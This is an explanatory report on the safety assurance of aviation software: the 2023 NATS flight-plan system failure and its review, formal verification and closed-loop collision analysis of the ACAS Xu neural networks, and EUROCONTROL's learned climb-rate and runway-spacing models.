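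NATS and the panel disagreed about whether the whole system had to stop. The panel thought the software should have set the bad plan aside and kept running. NATS replied that the program could not determine whether one plan was affected or many. The supplier added that later messages amend earlier ones, so losing one could corrupt those that followed. NATS also told the panel that the program could not have passed the plan to staff, because the error prevented it from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue.

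Tests in June 2024 weakened NATS's case. They showed that the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R had a separate check that would have detected the nonsensical result, sent the plan to staff and continued with the rest. The supplier left this check out when it largely rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had not known that it existed. For this error, at least, the program could have protected separation by stopping one plan instead of all of them, as long as somebody dealt with that plan in time. Plans arrive about four hours before the aircraft does, and staff already corrected a small number of rejected plans by hand.

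### Deterministic software can still meet an unforeseen input

Because the program was deterministic, the same flight plan stopped it every time. After the failure, this let the engineers trace the cause exactly and test a correction, but it had not helped them anticipate the plan.

NATS had foreseen part of the problem. Its design guide covered duplicate waypoints, but the supplier has acknowledged missing that logic during coding. The formal requirement was only that the program work out the British part of the route from the entry and exit points. NATS had not fully turned the guide's detailed steps into requirements, and the tests, which used large numbers of historic and simulated plans, concentrated on the final output. Conventional assurance standards rely on tracing each requirement to code and tests, which cannot expose a missing step that nobody has written as a requirement.

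As NATS argues, nobody can test every combination of conditions in a complex system. But testers can check a general rule, such as that a flight must enter British airspace before leaving it, without foreseeing the combination that would break it. They could also have generated artificial plans full of duplicate names, since the guide had already identified duplicates as a problem.

Both NATS and the supplier pointed out that FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this situation, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. If plans are treated as independent trials, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in five million (three divided by the number of trials). At roughly three million plans a year, a program with that failure rate would stop about every 20 months. The total also combines two versions of the software,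 and only plans processed since the 2021 rewrite are evidence about the version that failed. In its preliminary report, NATS was certain that no such plan had ever been filed, because the two systems had never both stopped before. But before the rewrite, the program could have passed such a plan to staff without stopping, so the lack of earlier stoppages doesn't show that none was filed in those years.

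The CAA had audited neither the 2018 system nor the 2021 rewrite, because it thought significant safety risks unlikely. No safety incidents occurred on the day, which supports that judgement. But if a regulator chooses which systems to audit by their safety risk, it will tend not to audit those whose failure mainly grounds aircraft.

### Identical backups share their faults

The two FPRSA-R systems stood in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, which protects against hardware failure. If each machine is out of action for one hour in 10,000, and the breakdowns are independent, both will be out together for only one hour in 100 million. But the machines ran the same software, so any flight plan that stopped one would also stop the other. The second machine added no protection against this kind of fault, called a common-cause or common-mode failure. A second copy of a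 neural network given the same input would also add no protection against such a fault.

One remedy is software diversity, in which the backup runs a program written by different people. NATS uses it for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but says that the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second program is the main obstacle elsewhere. Neither NATS nor the supplier knew of any air navigation provider that used diverse software for flight plans. It might well have worked here, since the design guide was right and the mistake was in the coding. It would not help if both teams worked from the same faulty specification.

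A cheaper remedy is to prevent the backup from receiving the input that stopped the main system. The supplier agreed with the CAA panel that, with hindsight, the design should have done this.

### How much traffic the fallback could carry

FPRSA-R typically handled 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could type in only about 60. The main control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for the job, and a single printer produced all incoming plans in a format that staff had to convert by hand. The other centre, Prestwick, also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter full plans.

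Managers also had to restrict traffic before the four hours of stored data ran out. NATS estimates that entering data by hand can keep it accurate for only about two hours before restrictions are needed. Restrictions also take time to work, because they hold only flights that have not yet left, and only at airports in and around Europe. Most eastbound transatlantic flights were already in the air. Managers therefore imposed the first limits at 11:00 to prevent an overload from 12:30, when the stored data would run out. Some NATS staff had expected to need restrictions only towards the end of the four hours.

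NATS calculated that raising manual capacity to 80% of the automatic rate would take about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff prevented the entire cost of a failure like this one, they would recover their own cost only if such a failure occurred at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected the extra typing to introduce more errors. The panel accepted that the expense was not justified, but asked NATS to look for more limited improvements.

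The manual fallback was enough for safety because managers could reduce traffic to a level it could handle. Designers of a fallback therefore need to know how much traffic will remain after restrictions and how quickly the restrictions take effect. A tool that helps controllers separate aircraft already in their sector needs a stronger fallback, because those aircraft cannot be held on the ground.

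### What had changed by 2026

NATS installed a correction for the duplicate-waypoint fault on the night of 18 September 2023, three weeks after the failure. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) reported that 32 of the panel's 34 recommendations had been closed by December 2025. NERL is NATS's en-route subsidiary. The last two recommendations concerned contingency arrangements and a forum for senior leaders from NATS and its customers. After these were closed, the CAA's *Addendum* (2026), published in June, described all 34 as either complete or "embedded" in continuing policies and practices.

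"Embedded" can mean that the work is still to come. The CAA applied the term to new powers for enforcing passengers' rights that still needed legislation, and to a review of NATS's financial incentives that it expects to finish in 2028. NATS's penalty for missing its 2023 delay targets was about £1.8 million, a small fraction of what the failure cost others. The CAA also applied the term to the recommendation to give more weight to lost capacity when choosing which systems to audit, though it was still recruiting the specialists to do so.

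The recommendations on software are complete, but they required less than the panel's criticisms might suggest. NATS had to review its software assurance process, and the CAA is monitoring the resulting changes. NATS also had to review its policy on software diversity and explain which systems have it, but it didn't have to write a second program for flight plans. None of the 34 recommendations required FPRSA-R to set bad plans aside, although the CAA undertook in July 2024 to ensure that the system could keep running after errors that nobody had specified. NATS plans to replace FPRSA-R and the older system it feeds in 2030, by which time the staff who know them best will have retired.

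## Verifying the neural networks built for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

The British flight-plan program stopped on an input that nobody had thought to test. A program called a verifier can sometimes prove that a small neural network gives no bad output for any input in a stated range, including inputs that no tester would think of. Researchers have tried this on 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. By 2026 the best verifiers could settle each standard question about these networks in under two minutes, but the same networks can still steer an aircraft into a collision.

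### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a family of planned successors, with ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu can tell an aircraft to turn as well as to climb or descend, and the networks deal only with turns. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe an encounter by seven quantities:

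- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

Every second the system issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

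Engineers model the encounter as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules for choosing among the five advisories. The process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost for each step. Collisions have a very high cost and alerts a low one. In an invented example, a collision costs 1,000 and a second of turning costs 1. If flying straight on leads to a collision with a probability of 0.5% and turning reduces that to 0.1%, flying on has an expected cost of 5 and turning has an expected cost of 2 (1 for the turn and 1 for the remaining collision risk), so the best advisory is to turn. If the intruder is further to the side and the probabilities are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected costs are 0.5 for flying on and 1.1 for turning, so an alert would be a nuisance.

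A real encounter involves many decisions in a row. Dynamic programming handles this by working backwards from the end of the encounter. The score Q of advisory a in state s is:

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × the lowest Q available in s′

Once a computer has the scores for the final second, it can calculate those for the second before, and so on. The result is a table with five scores for every state on a grid. Sensors are imprecise, so in flight the system looks up the scores at the grid point nearest to each of several possible positions of the intruder. It weights the scores by how likely each position is, adds them up for each advisory, and takes the advisory with the best total. Any replacement for the table therefore has to reproduce the scores, not just the best advisory.

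### From two gigabytes to under three megabytes

The grid for turns has 120 million states and 600 million scores, which take up over 2 GB of storage. This table is already a thinned-out version of one that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Certified avionics computers are often old, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues thought anything below 120 MB would fit on existing hardware.

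They trained a neural network to compute the five scores from the seven quantities. It has about 600,000 parameters and takes up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Across all the grid points, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2% of states. Decision trees, a simpler kind of learned model, differed in more than 6%, even at sizes up to 100 MB.

Two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can change which one ranks best. A network trained in the usual way, to minimise the squared error, reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72% to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then gave extra weight to errors in the direction that could change the ranking, and the share rose to between 90% and 94%.

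The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which is too slow for a system that may have to consider 30 intruders every second. Forty-five small networks therefore replaced it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each has five inputs, and together they run slightly faster than the table. In ten million simulated encounters, the final version had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table, but it reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often.

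The 45 networks that researchers verify are an early research prototype, so their faults are not evidence of faults in a system in service. The table-based version of ACAS Xu flew on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, two years before Julian and other colleagues published a network version. In 2018 they expected ACAS Xa, which also uses tables, to become the next international standard for large airliners.

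### What a verifier has to prove

When a neural network replaces hand-written code, a successful test at 4.9 miles does not show that the network will behave correctly at 4.8 miles. A verifier can cover the untested inputs. It takes a network N, a region X of possible inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove the property that N(x) is in Y for every x in X. It searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it shows that no counterexample exists, the property is proved.

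Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten such properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The third requires that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory. These networks give the best advisory the lowest score, so in symbols the property is:

- **For every input with** 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 feet per second
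- **the output must satisfy** y(clear) > min{y(weak left), y(weak right), y(strong left), y(strong right)}

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of 3.10 radians is within 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite. The previous advisory and τ don't appear because they determine which of the 45 networks runs. The property applies to all but the three networks for aircraft that have had no alert and are at least a minute from losing vertical separation.

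### Splitting cases in a network of two neurons

Each neuron in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron is linear in each case, and linear problems are easy to solve.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

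- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property to prove is that y is always below 1.5. The verifier can start with the range of each neuron. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which is not good enough. The bound is loose because it ignores the fact that the two neurons can't both be large at once. The verifier therefore splits on the first neuron:

- **If x ≥ 0**, then h₁ = x. Since −x is not positive, h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
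- **If x ≤ 0**, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Both cases satisfy the property, which proves it. If the property had been that y is always below 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

Two neurons have four combinations of cases, but here a single split settled both. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the general verification problem is NP-hard, as is assigning delay across a network of airports and sectors. In both problems, finding a solution depends on bounds tight enough to discard most branches without examining them.

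### Reluplex in 2017

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers could handle only a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only after five corrections have failed. In many runs, splitting about a tenth of the neurons in this way was enough to resolve the rest.

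Katz and colleagues obtained these results, with run times added up over all the networks that they solved for each property:

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
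| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear" is not the best | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: "clear" is not the best | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
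| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The total was 130 proofs, 36 refutations and 5 timeouts, which took about ten days of computing. On eight simpler problems with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

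A refutation can reveal a fault in the network or in the property itself. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged their behaviour acceptable. The networks favour repeating the previous advisory, so after an earlier turn they may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away. In that case the property was wrong. A verifier cannot detect such mistakes, so somebody still has to validate the properties.

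Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, which also interests regulators. A network is robust at a given input if no small change to that input alters the advisory. For two of the five inputs they tried, Reluplex found a small change that altered the advisory. For another, it took four hours to prove that the largest permitted changes did not alter the advisory.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

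Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which every tool gets the same problems and equally expensive hardware. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools.

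The competition's ACAS Xu set has 186 problems because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Each proved 139 and refuted 47, including the 35 failures of property 2 that Katz and colleagues considered acceptable. Six other tools solved at least 95%, and even a deliberately simple baseline program solved half.

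Most of the progress comes from better bounds and from graphics processors, which can examine many branches at once. The leading tools bound each neuron with a linear function of the input instead of a fixed range. In the two-neuron network, h₁ never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2 for any x between −1 and 1. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, which proves that y stays below 1.5 without any splitting.

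The ACAS Xu networks are small, with about 13,000 parameters each. Larger networks with more inputs are harder to verify. The best tool solved 38 of 60 image-recognition problems chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty.

Verifiers are software and can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool made 955 such errors, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes its counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, made one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months.

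Users can easily catch a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong proof is more dangerous because most tools give them nothing to check. Ladner and colleagues list, as a longer-term goal, producing proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would certify a tool's result in the same way that the penalties certify a lower bound on delay. Until then, the best available evidence is agreement between tools, which is weaker evidence when the tools use similar methods. For example, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN optimise their straight-line bounds in much the same way, so the same mistake could affect both.

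### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after each operation, so the network on board an aircraft computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's result wrong. They used image classifiers, not the ACAS Xu networks, and a verifier designed to either prove or refute each property. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove that no permitted change to the pixels would alter the classification. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering it and added random adjustments of less than a millionth of the brightness scale. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a permitted change that altered the classification,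 although the verifier had reported that none existed.

The 320 cases came from testing 64 images with each of five routines for running the same network. One routine for graphics processors failed on 8 images, and another, which is faster but rounds less accurately, failed on 32. A proof may therefore stop holding when a developer changes the processor or the software library, even if every parameter stays the same.

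This risk seems modest for a collision avoidance system. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs on the edge of a proof, and no intruder aircraft will control its position to seven decimal places. Two advisories also have almost equal scores at such an edge, so if the scores are right, choosing the second-best is only slightly worse. The consequence for the safety argument is more serious, because an engineer who has proved a property "for every input" may feel justified in dropping the tests that would have caught an exception.

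There are several remedies for rounding error, but each has a drawback. A developer can prove the property with a margin, but Jia and Rinard point out that this guarantees nothing unless somebody has bounded the rounding error. A verifier can round every bound in the cautious direction, but this works only for a specified way of running the network. Exact arithmetic is probably too slow. Networks restricted to a coarse set of values avoid the problem, but researchers know less about training them. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this was no guarantee.

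The competition tightened its rules on this point in 2026. A counterexample now overturns another tool's proof only if it meets the specification with no tolerance for error when the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands.

### Two aircraft in motion

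Even a flawless proof of property 3 does little to establish whether the aircraft will collide. At the speeds the property covers, they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways, so if both are at the same height, the correct advisory comes too late to help.

The property concerns one run of one network. In flight, the network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and a second later the system runs a network again, possibly a different one. A "closed-loop" analysis covers this cycle. Bak and Tran (2022) carried one out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their assumptions favour the system: its sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys each advisory at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and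 the intruder flies in a straight line.

They started from collisions and worked backwards:

1. They counted as a collision any state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation. They divided these states into about 1.27 million pieces.
2. For each piece, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on each grid point, and kept only the points where the output was the advisory that leads to the collision.
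4. They repeated this until no earlier states were left, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case they had found a path from a safe start to a collision.
5. They replayed that path with the original networks and no rounding, to see whether the collision still happened.

The search found collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder comes up from behind while the slower aircraft is already moving clear of its path. The system then orders a turn that takes the aircraft back into the intruder's way, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. Bak and Tran think the likely cause is that θ, the direction to the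 intruder, jumps from −π to π at that point. The network receives a completely different number even though the real direction has hardly changed.

Random simulation would have had trouble finding some of these cases. Batches of 1.5 million encounters produced an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same height, and only 0.07 when they were converging vertically. Random simulation also missed the collisions at more unusual combinations of speed.

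Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. These speeds, about 590 knots or more, are faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof took 32 minutes and covers only a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid. It also checks for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft approaching at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision in the original system.

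How much this counts against the networks depends on the standard used. No avoidance system can prevent every collision with a faster aircraft that manoeuvres badly, so developers usually compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. By that measure, the networks did about as well as the table. The overtaking intruder case is still hard to excuse, because the system made matters worse even under ideal assumptions. Despite the title of their paper, Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so some of the collisions may come from the original table rather than its compression.

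### Checking against the table and adding a safety net

A developer who already has good evidence for the table could try to show that the networks behave in the same way. Comparing them at all 120 million grid points is straightforward, but real inputs fall between those points, where the table-based system uses the nearest grid point while a network's scores vary continuously. A verifier could cover the gaps by proving that the network gives the table's advisory throughout the small cell around each grid point. Some of these proofs are bound to fail, because the boundary between two advisories will never be in exactly the same place in the network as in the table.

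As a safety net, the system could carry the original table entries for the cells where the proof fails and use them instead of the network. A rough calculation suggests that these entries might fit in memory. If 2% of cells fail, as in the grid comparison for the single large network, the system has to store 2.4 million entries. Each entry has five four-byte scores, which take up 48 MB in total, and a four-byte label to identify the cell, which adds about 10 MB. The total of about 58 MB is well below the 120 MB that existing hardware can hold. But proving agreement across a whole cell is harder than finding it at one point, so the real share of failed cells would be higher, and above about 4% the entries would no longer fit.

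Another solution is to round the inputs before they reach the network. The network then behaves like a large lookup table, so a computer can run it once for every possible input and compare the results with the original. This works for networks of any size or type and doesn't need a verifier. However, the aircraft must also use the rounded inputs, and the check must run the network the same way the aircraft does.

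Either comparison has to include the conventional code around the networks. Julian and colleagues describe a version in which one penalty on "clear of conflict" was hard for the networks to learn because it makes the score jump suddenly. They removed the penalty from the training data and calculated it with a short formula after the network had run. Other score adjustments also come after the network. A property proved for a network's raw scores may therefore not hold for the advisory that the aircraft receives. But engineers can trace and test a short formula by the usual methods, so moving safety rules out of the network makes them easier to assure.

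A network that matched the table would let a developer reuse the evidence collected for the table, but it would also reproduce the table's faults. A safety net that checks the geometry directly could catch some of those faults. It might project both flight paths forward and reject any turn that changes a clear miss into a predicted collision, as in the case of the overtaking intruder. That check is simple enough to trace line by line, but it would still depend on a guess about what the intruder will do next. With a collision close, the safety net would also have to supply a safe alternative to the rejected advisory itself, within seconds.

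## Learned predictions of aircraft trajectories and runway spacing

The networks built for ACAS Xu replaced a table, so engineers could compare their outputs with the table at every grid point. No such table exists for a model that predicts an aircraft's climb rate or its time to the runway. Engineers can only compare its predictions with past flights, and later flights may differ. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* works through two European examples. One predicts climb and descent rates, mainly for traffic forecasts. The other helps set the distance between aircraft that are about to land, where there is much less time to recover from an error.

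### Climb and descent rates

A four-dimensional trajectory is a prediction of an aircraft's position and altitude over time. EUROCONTROL calculates one when an airline files a flight plan, and recalculates it when the plan changes or the flight deviates from the prediction. According to EASA, this produces roughly 300 million trajectories on a day with 30,000 flights. Flow managers use them to forecast traffic in each sector, and controllers and airline dispatchers also receive them.

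The established method takes climb and descent rates from BADA, a database of typical performance for each aircraft type. Krastev (2021), in *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation*, explains that real flights differ from these rates, partly because nobody knows an aircraft's take-off weight hours in advance. EUROCONTROL engineers trained a neural network to replace this one step. It predicts the rate for one band of height at a time. For climbs it has ten inputs:

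- the aircraft's type and registration, and the airline
- the latitude and longitude of the departure and destination airports
- the day of the year
- the height band, and the climb rate in the original trajectory

The training data cover flights in EUROCONTROL's area from January 2018 to September 2020, about 370 million samples. The engineers set aside 5% at random for the final test. They apparently drew individual samples, not whole flights, so the network may have trained on one part of a climb and then been tested on another part of the same climb, which is easier than predicting a new flight. According to the account, the engineers also discarded climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute as physically unrealistic, which removed 0.1% of the samples. Airliners routinely climb at twice that rate, so the figure must be a misprint, but a reviewer would have to check the code to be sure.

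In the final test, the network's predictions were closer to the recorded rates than BADA's. The engineers then replayed three days of traffic to compare the two methods across the whole European network:

| Day replayed | Reduction in average | Reduction in maximum | Within the training period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | 5.5% | 10.7% | Yes |
| 10 August 2020 | 6.1% | 11.0% | Yes |
| 18 December 2020 | 4.6% | 8.5% | No |

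EASA doesn't name the quantity or its unit, but it is presumably a measure of error, since a lower value counts as an improvement. Only the December day's flights came from outside the training period, and the gain was smallest on that day. One day is too little data to tell whether that was chance. Even the best gain is modest, so going back to BADA when the network fails loses little accuracy.

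In February 2021 Krastev described the project as exploratory. The evidence section of the safety case was still blank, pending a decision on whether to implement the network. According to EASA's later account, nobody had yet tested the network on abnormal data, such as an unknown airport. The public evidence therefore supports treating the network as a trial, not an operational system, as of 2026.

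EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls the upper airspace over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, already uses learned trajectory prediction. According to ECAC News' *Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2021), flow managers there had by then used it for more than two years to predict routes, take-off times and areas of complex traffic. The centre's safety department took a lot of persuading, but accepted the argument that the worst outcome is a wrong prediction, which conventional software also produces. This argument is convincing for a single flight, but each retraining can change which flights the model gets wrong, and flow managers who had learned to allow for the old errors then have to learn the new ones.

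### Spacing on final approach

An aircraft leaves a wake of turbulent air that can upset the aircraft behind it. Controllers therefore separate landing aircraft by a minimum distance that depends on their wake categories. Suppose the minimum for one pair is six nautical miles. With no wind, a follower flying at 150 knots covers that distance in 144 seconds. A 25-knot headwind reduces its speed over the ground to 125 knots, so the same six miles take 173 seconds. The runway then handles fewer landings. Time-based separation keeps the interval at 144 seconds, which corresponds to 5.0 miles at 125 knots.

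Controllers can't do this calculation for every pair, so a tool draws two markers behind the leading aircraft on their screens. The final target distance is the gap required when the leader crosses the start of the runway. The initial target distance is the larger gap required earlier, because the leader slows down first and the follower catches up. This second marker is the basis of "optimised runway delivery", which means delivering each pair close to the minimum gap without going below it.

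EUROCONTROL's COAST service trains models for spacing tools on an airport's own records. One model predicts how long an aircraft will take to reach the runway from each of 80 points over the last 20 kilometres. Its inputs are the aircraft's type, wake category, airline and origin, the runway, the time of day, and the wind, temperature and pressure along the approach. Other models calculate a safety buffer to add to the distance between aircraft. The alternatives are a formula that uses only aircraft type and wind, and fixed distances to which controllers add a margin based on experience.

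According to EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, COAST puts all flights from the same day in either the training set or the test set. A random split of pairs would not work, because one aircraft can follow in one pair and lead in another. Splitting by day is a stricter test than the one for climb rates. De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues say in *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* that COAST and a spacing tool can raise the number of landings at busy times by up to 5% in light winds, and by more in strong winds. Neither document gives the number of flights in the training data or the error in seconds.

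Time-based separation is in daily use. International Airport Review reports that Heathrow introduced it in 2015, using a tool from NATS and the technology company Leidos, and that it has cut delays from headwinds by more than 60%. COAST is a different product, so Heathrow's results are not evidence for it. In late 2021 ECAC News called COAST mature and listed it among applications expected to go live soon. Cramet (2024), in *AI for the Aviation Network*, presents it as a service for airports. None of these accounts names an airport where controllers work with COAST's models, so the public evidence in 2026 shows that COAST has been tested and is available, but not that it is in live use.

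Approach and tower controllers would use the markers directly. They can still leave a larger gap, but EASA points out that they cannot verify that the distance shown is safe. A controller will notice a marker that is far too close, but probably not one that is a mile too close. For this reason EASA first considered a higher automation category for the tool, but later decided against it because the controller keeps full authority. The expected assurance level is still only one step stricter than for the climb-rate network.

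### Two predictors with the same average error

Consider a made-up test of 1,000 pairs of aircraft, all of which need 5.0 miles:

| Predicted distance | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 miles (0.1 too much) | 500 pairs | 500 pairs |
| 5.0 miles (exact) | 0 | 190 pairs |
| 4.9 miles (0.1 too little) | 500 pairs | 300 pairs |
| 3.0 miles (2.0 too little) | 0 | 10 pairs |
| **Average size of error** | **0.1 miles** | **0.1 miles** |

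Predictors A and B have the same average error. An extra tenth of a mile of spacing would cover all of A's errors. B is exact more often and underpredicts less often, so many people would prefer it, but for ten pairs it would put the follower 86 seconds behind the leader instead of 144, in a much stronger wake.

Average error can be the same for a model that makes a few dangerous errors and one that makes many small ones. It also gives the same weight to a gap that is too large, which wastes runway time, and one that is too small, which can contribute to an accident. It is a reasonable measure for flow management, where errors on individual flights partly cancel out in sector traffic counts, but it is less suitable for final approach, where each pair of aircraft must be safely spaced.

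### Buffers and quantiles

De Petris and colleagues, who include developers of COAST, therefore judge a model by how often it predicts too little. They use a predictive model to estimate the expected value and a buffer model to estimate how much to add. If a provider accepts a shortfall in 2% of cases, the buffer model estimates the 0.98 quantile, which is the buffer that would be large enough in 98% of cases.

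A common way to train a model to predict a quantile is to penalise shortfalls more than excesses. For the 0.98 quantile, a one-mile shortfall counts 49 times as much as a one-mile excess (0.98 ÷ 0.02). The total penalty is then lowest when about 2% of cases fall short. The buffer can vary with the inputs, so an aircraft type with erratic approach speeds gets a larger one.

For wakes, COAST sets three such limits, intended to keep spacing as safe as before. Engineers first measure the times between aircraft spaced at the distance minimum in light wind. These times vary because aircraft fly at different speeds. In an invented example, half of the pairs might be less than 144 seconds apart, 10% less than 136 and 1% less than 130. With the new markers, the share of pairs below each of these times must be no higher, whatever the wind.

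However, these limits don't restrict how far below 130 seconds the remaining 1% may fall. With a buffer of 0.1 miles, for example, Predictor B is still too low for ten pairs in 1,000. That would just meet a 1% limit, but those ten pairs are 1.9 miles short. Covering them would take a two-mile buffer for every pair, which would put the marker further back than the old six-mile rule and leave the tool with no benefit.

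A better approach is to find out what the ten pairs have in common. If the follower in each is of a type that appears only 20 times in the test, the error rate for that type is 50%, even though the overall rate is 1%. COAST checks for such groups using "coverage functions", which calculate error rates separately for each aircraft type, airline, runway and wind band. They allow the learned models to be used only where the error rate is low enough and there is enough data. Elsewhere the tool uses cautious estimates, such as the worst-case behaviour in the aircraft's wake category.

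This method can miss failures in combinations of features. An aircraft type and an airline can each pass the check even though that airline's flights with that type fail it. De Petris and colleagues acknowledge that treating the features as independent is usually unrealistic, but checking combinations leaves fewer flights in each group. Even if no aircraft pair falls short, it takes about 300 pairs to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and few rare combinations will ever provide that many.

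### The limits on the displayed distance

Some fixed rules apply after the models have run. The leader must have left the runway before the follower lands, and both must stay at least the radar minimum apart. The tool calculates the final marker like this:

- **Wake distance** = the largest of the three learned wake distances, but no more than the distance-based minimum
- **Displayed distance** = the largest of the wake distance, the runway-occupancy distance and the radar minimum

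The pair that needs 5.0 miles for wake separation in a headwind, and 6.0 under the old rule, might also need 3.4 miles for runway occupancy and 3.0 for radar. If the learned models wrongly produced nine miles, the tool would display 6.0, and if they produced one mile, it would display 3.4. The rules therefore prevent absurd results, but they still allow a marker to be 1.6 miles too close for the wake.

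The tool converts the leader's time on the runway into the runway-occupancy distance using the same learned time-to-fly model as for the wake distance, along with another learned buffer. If the model underestimates the follower's speed, both distances come out too small, and only the radar minimum is unaffected.

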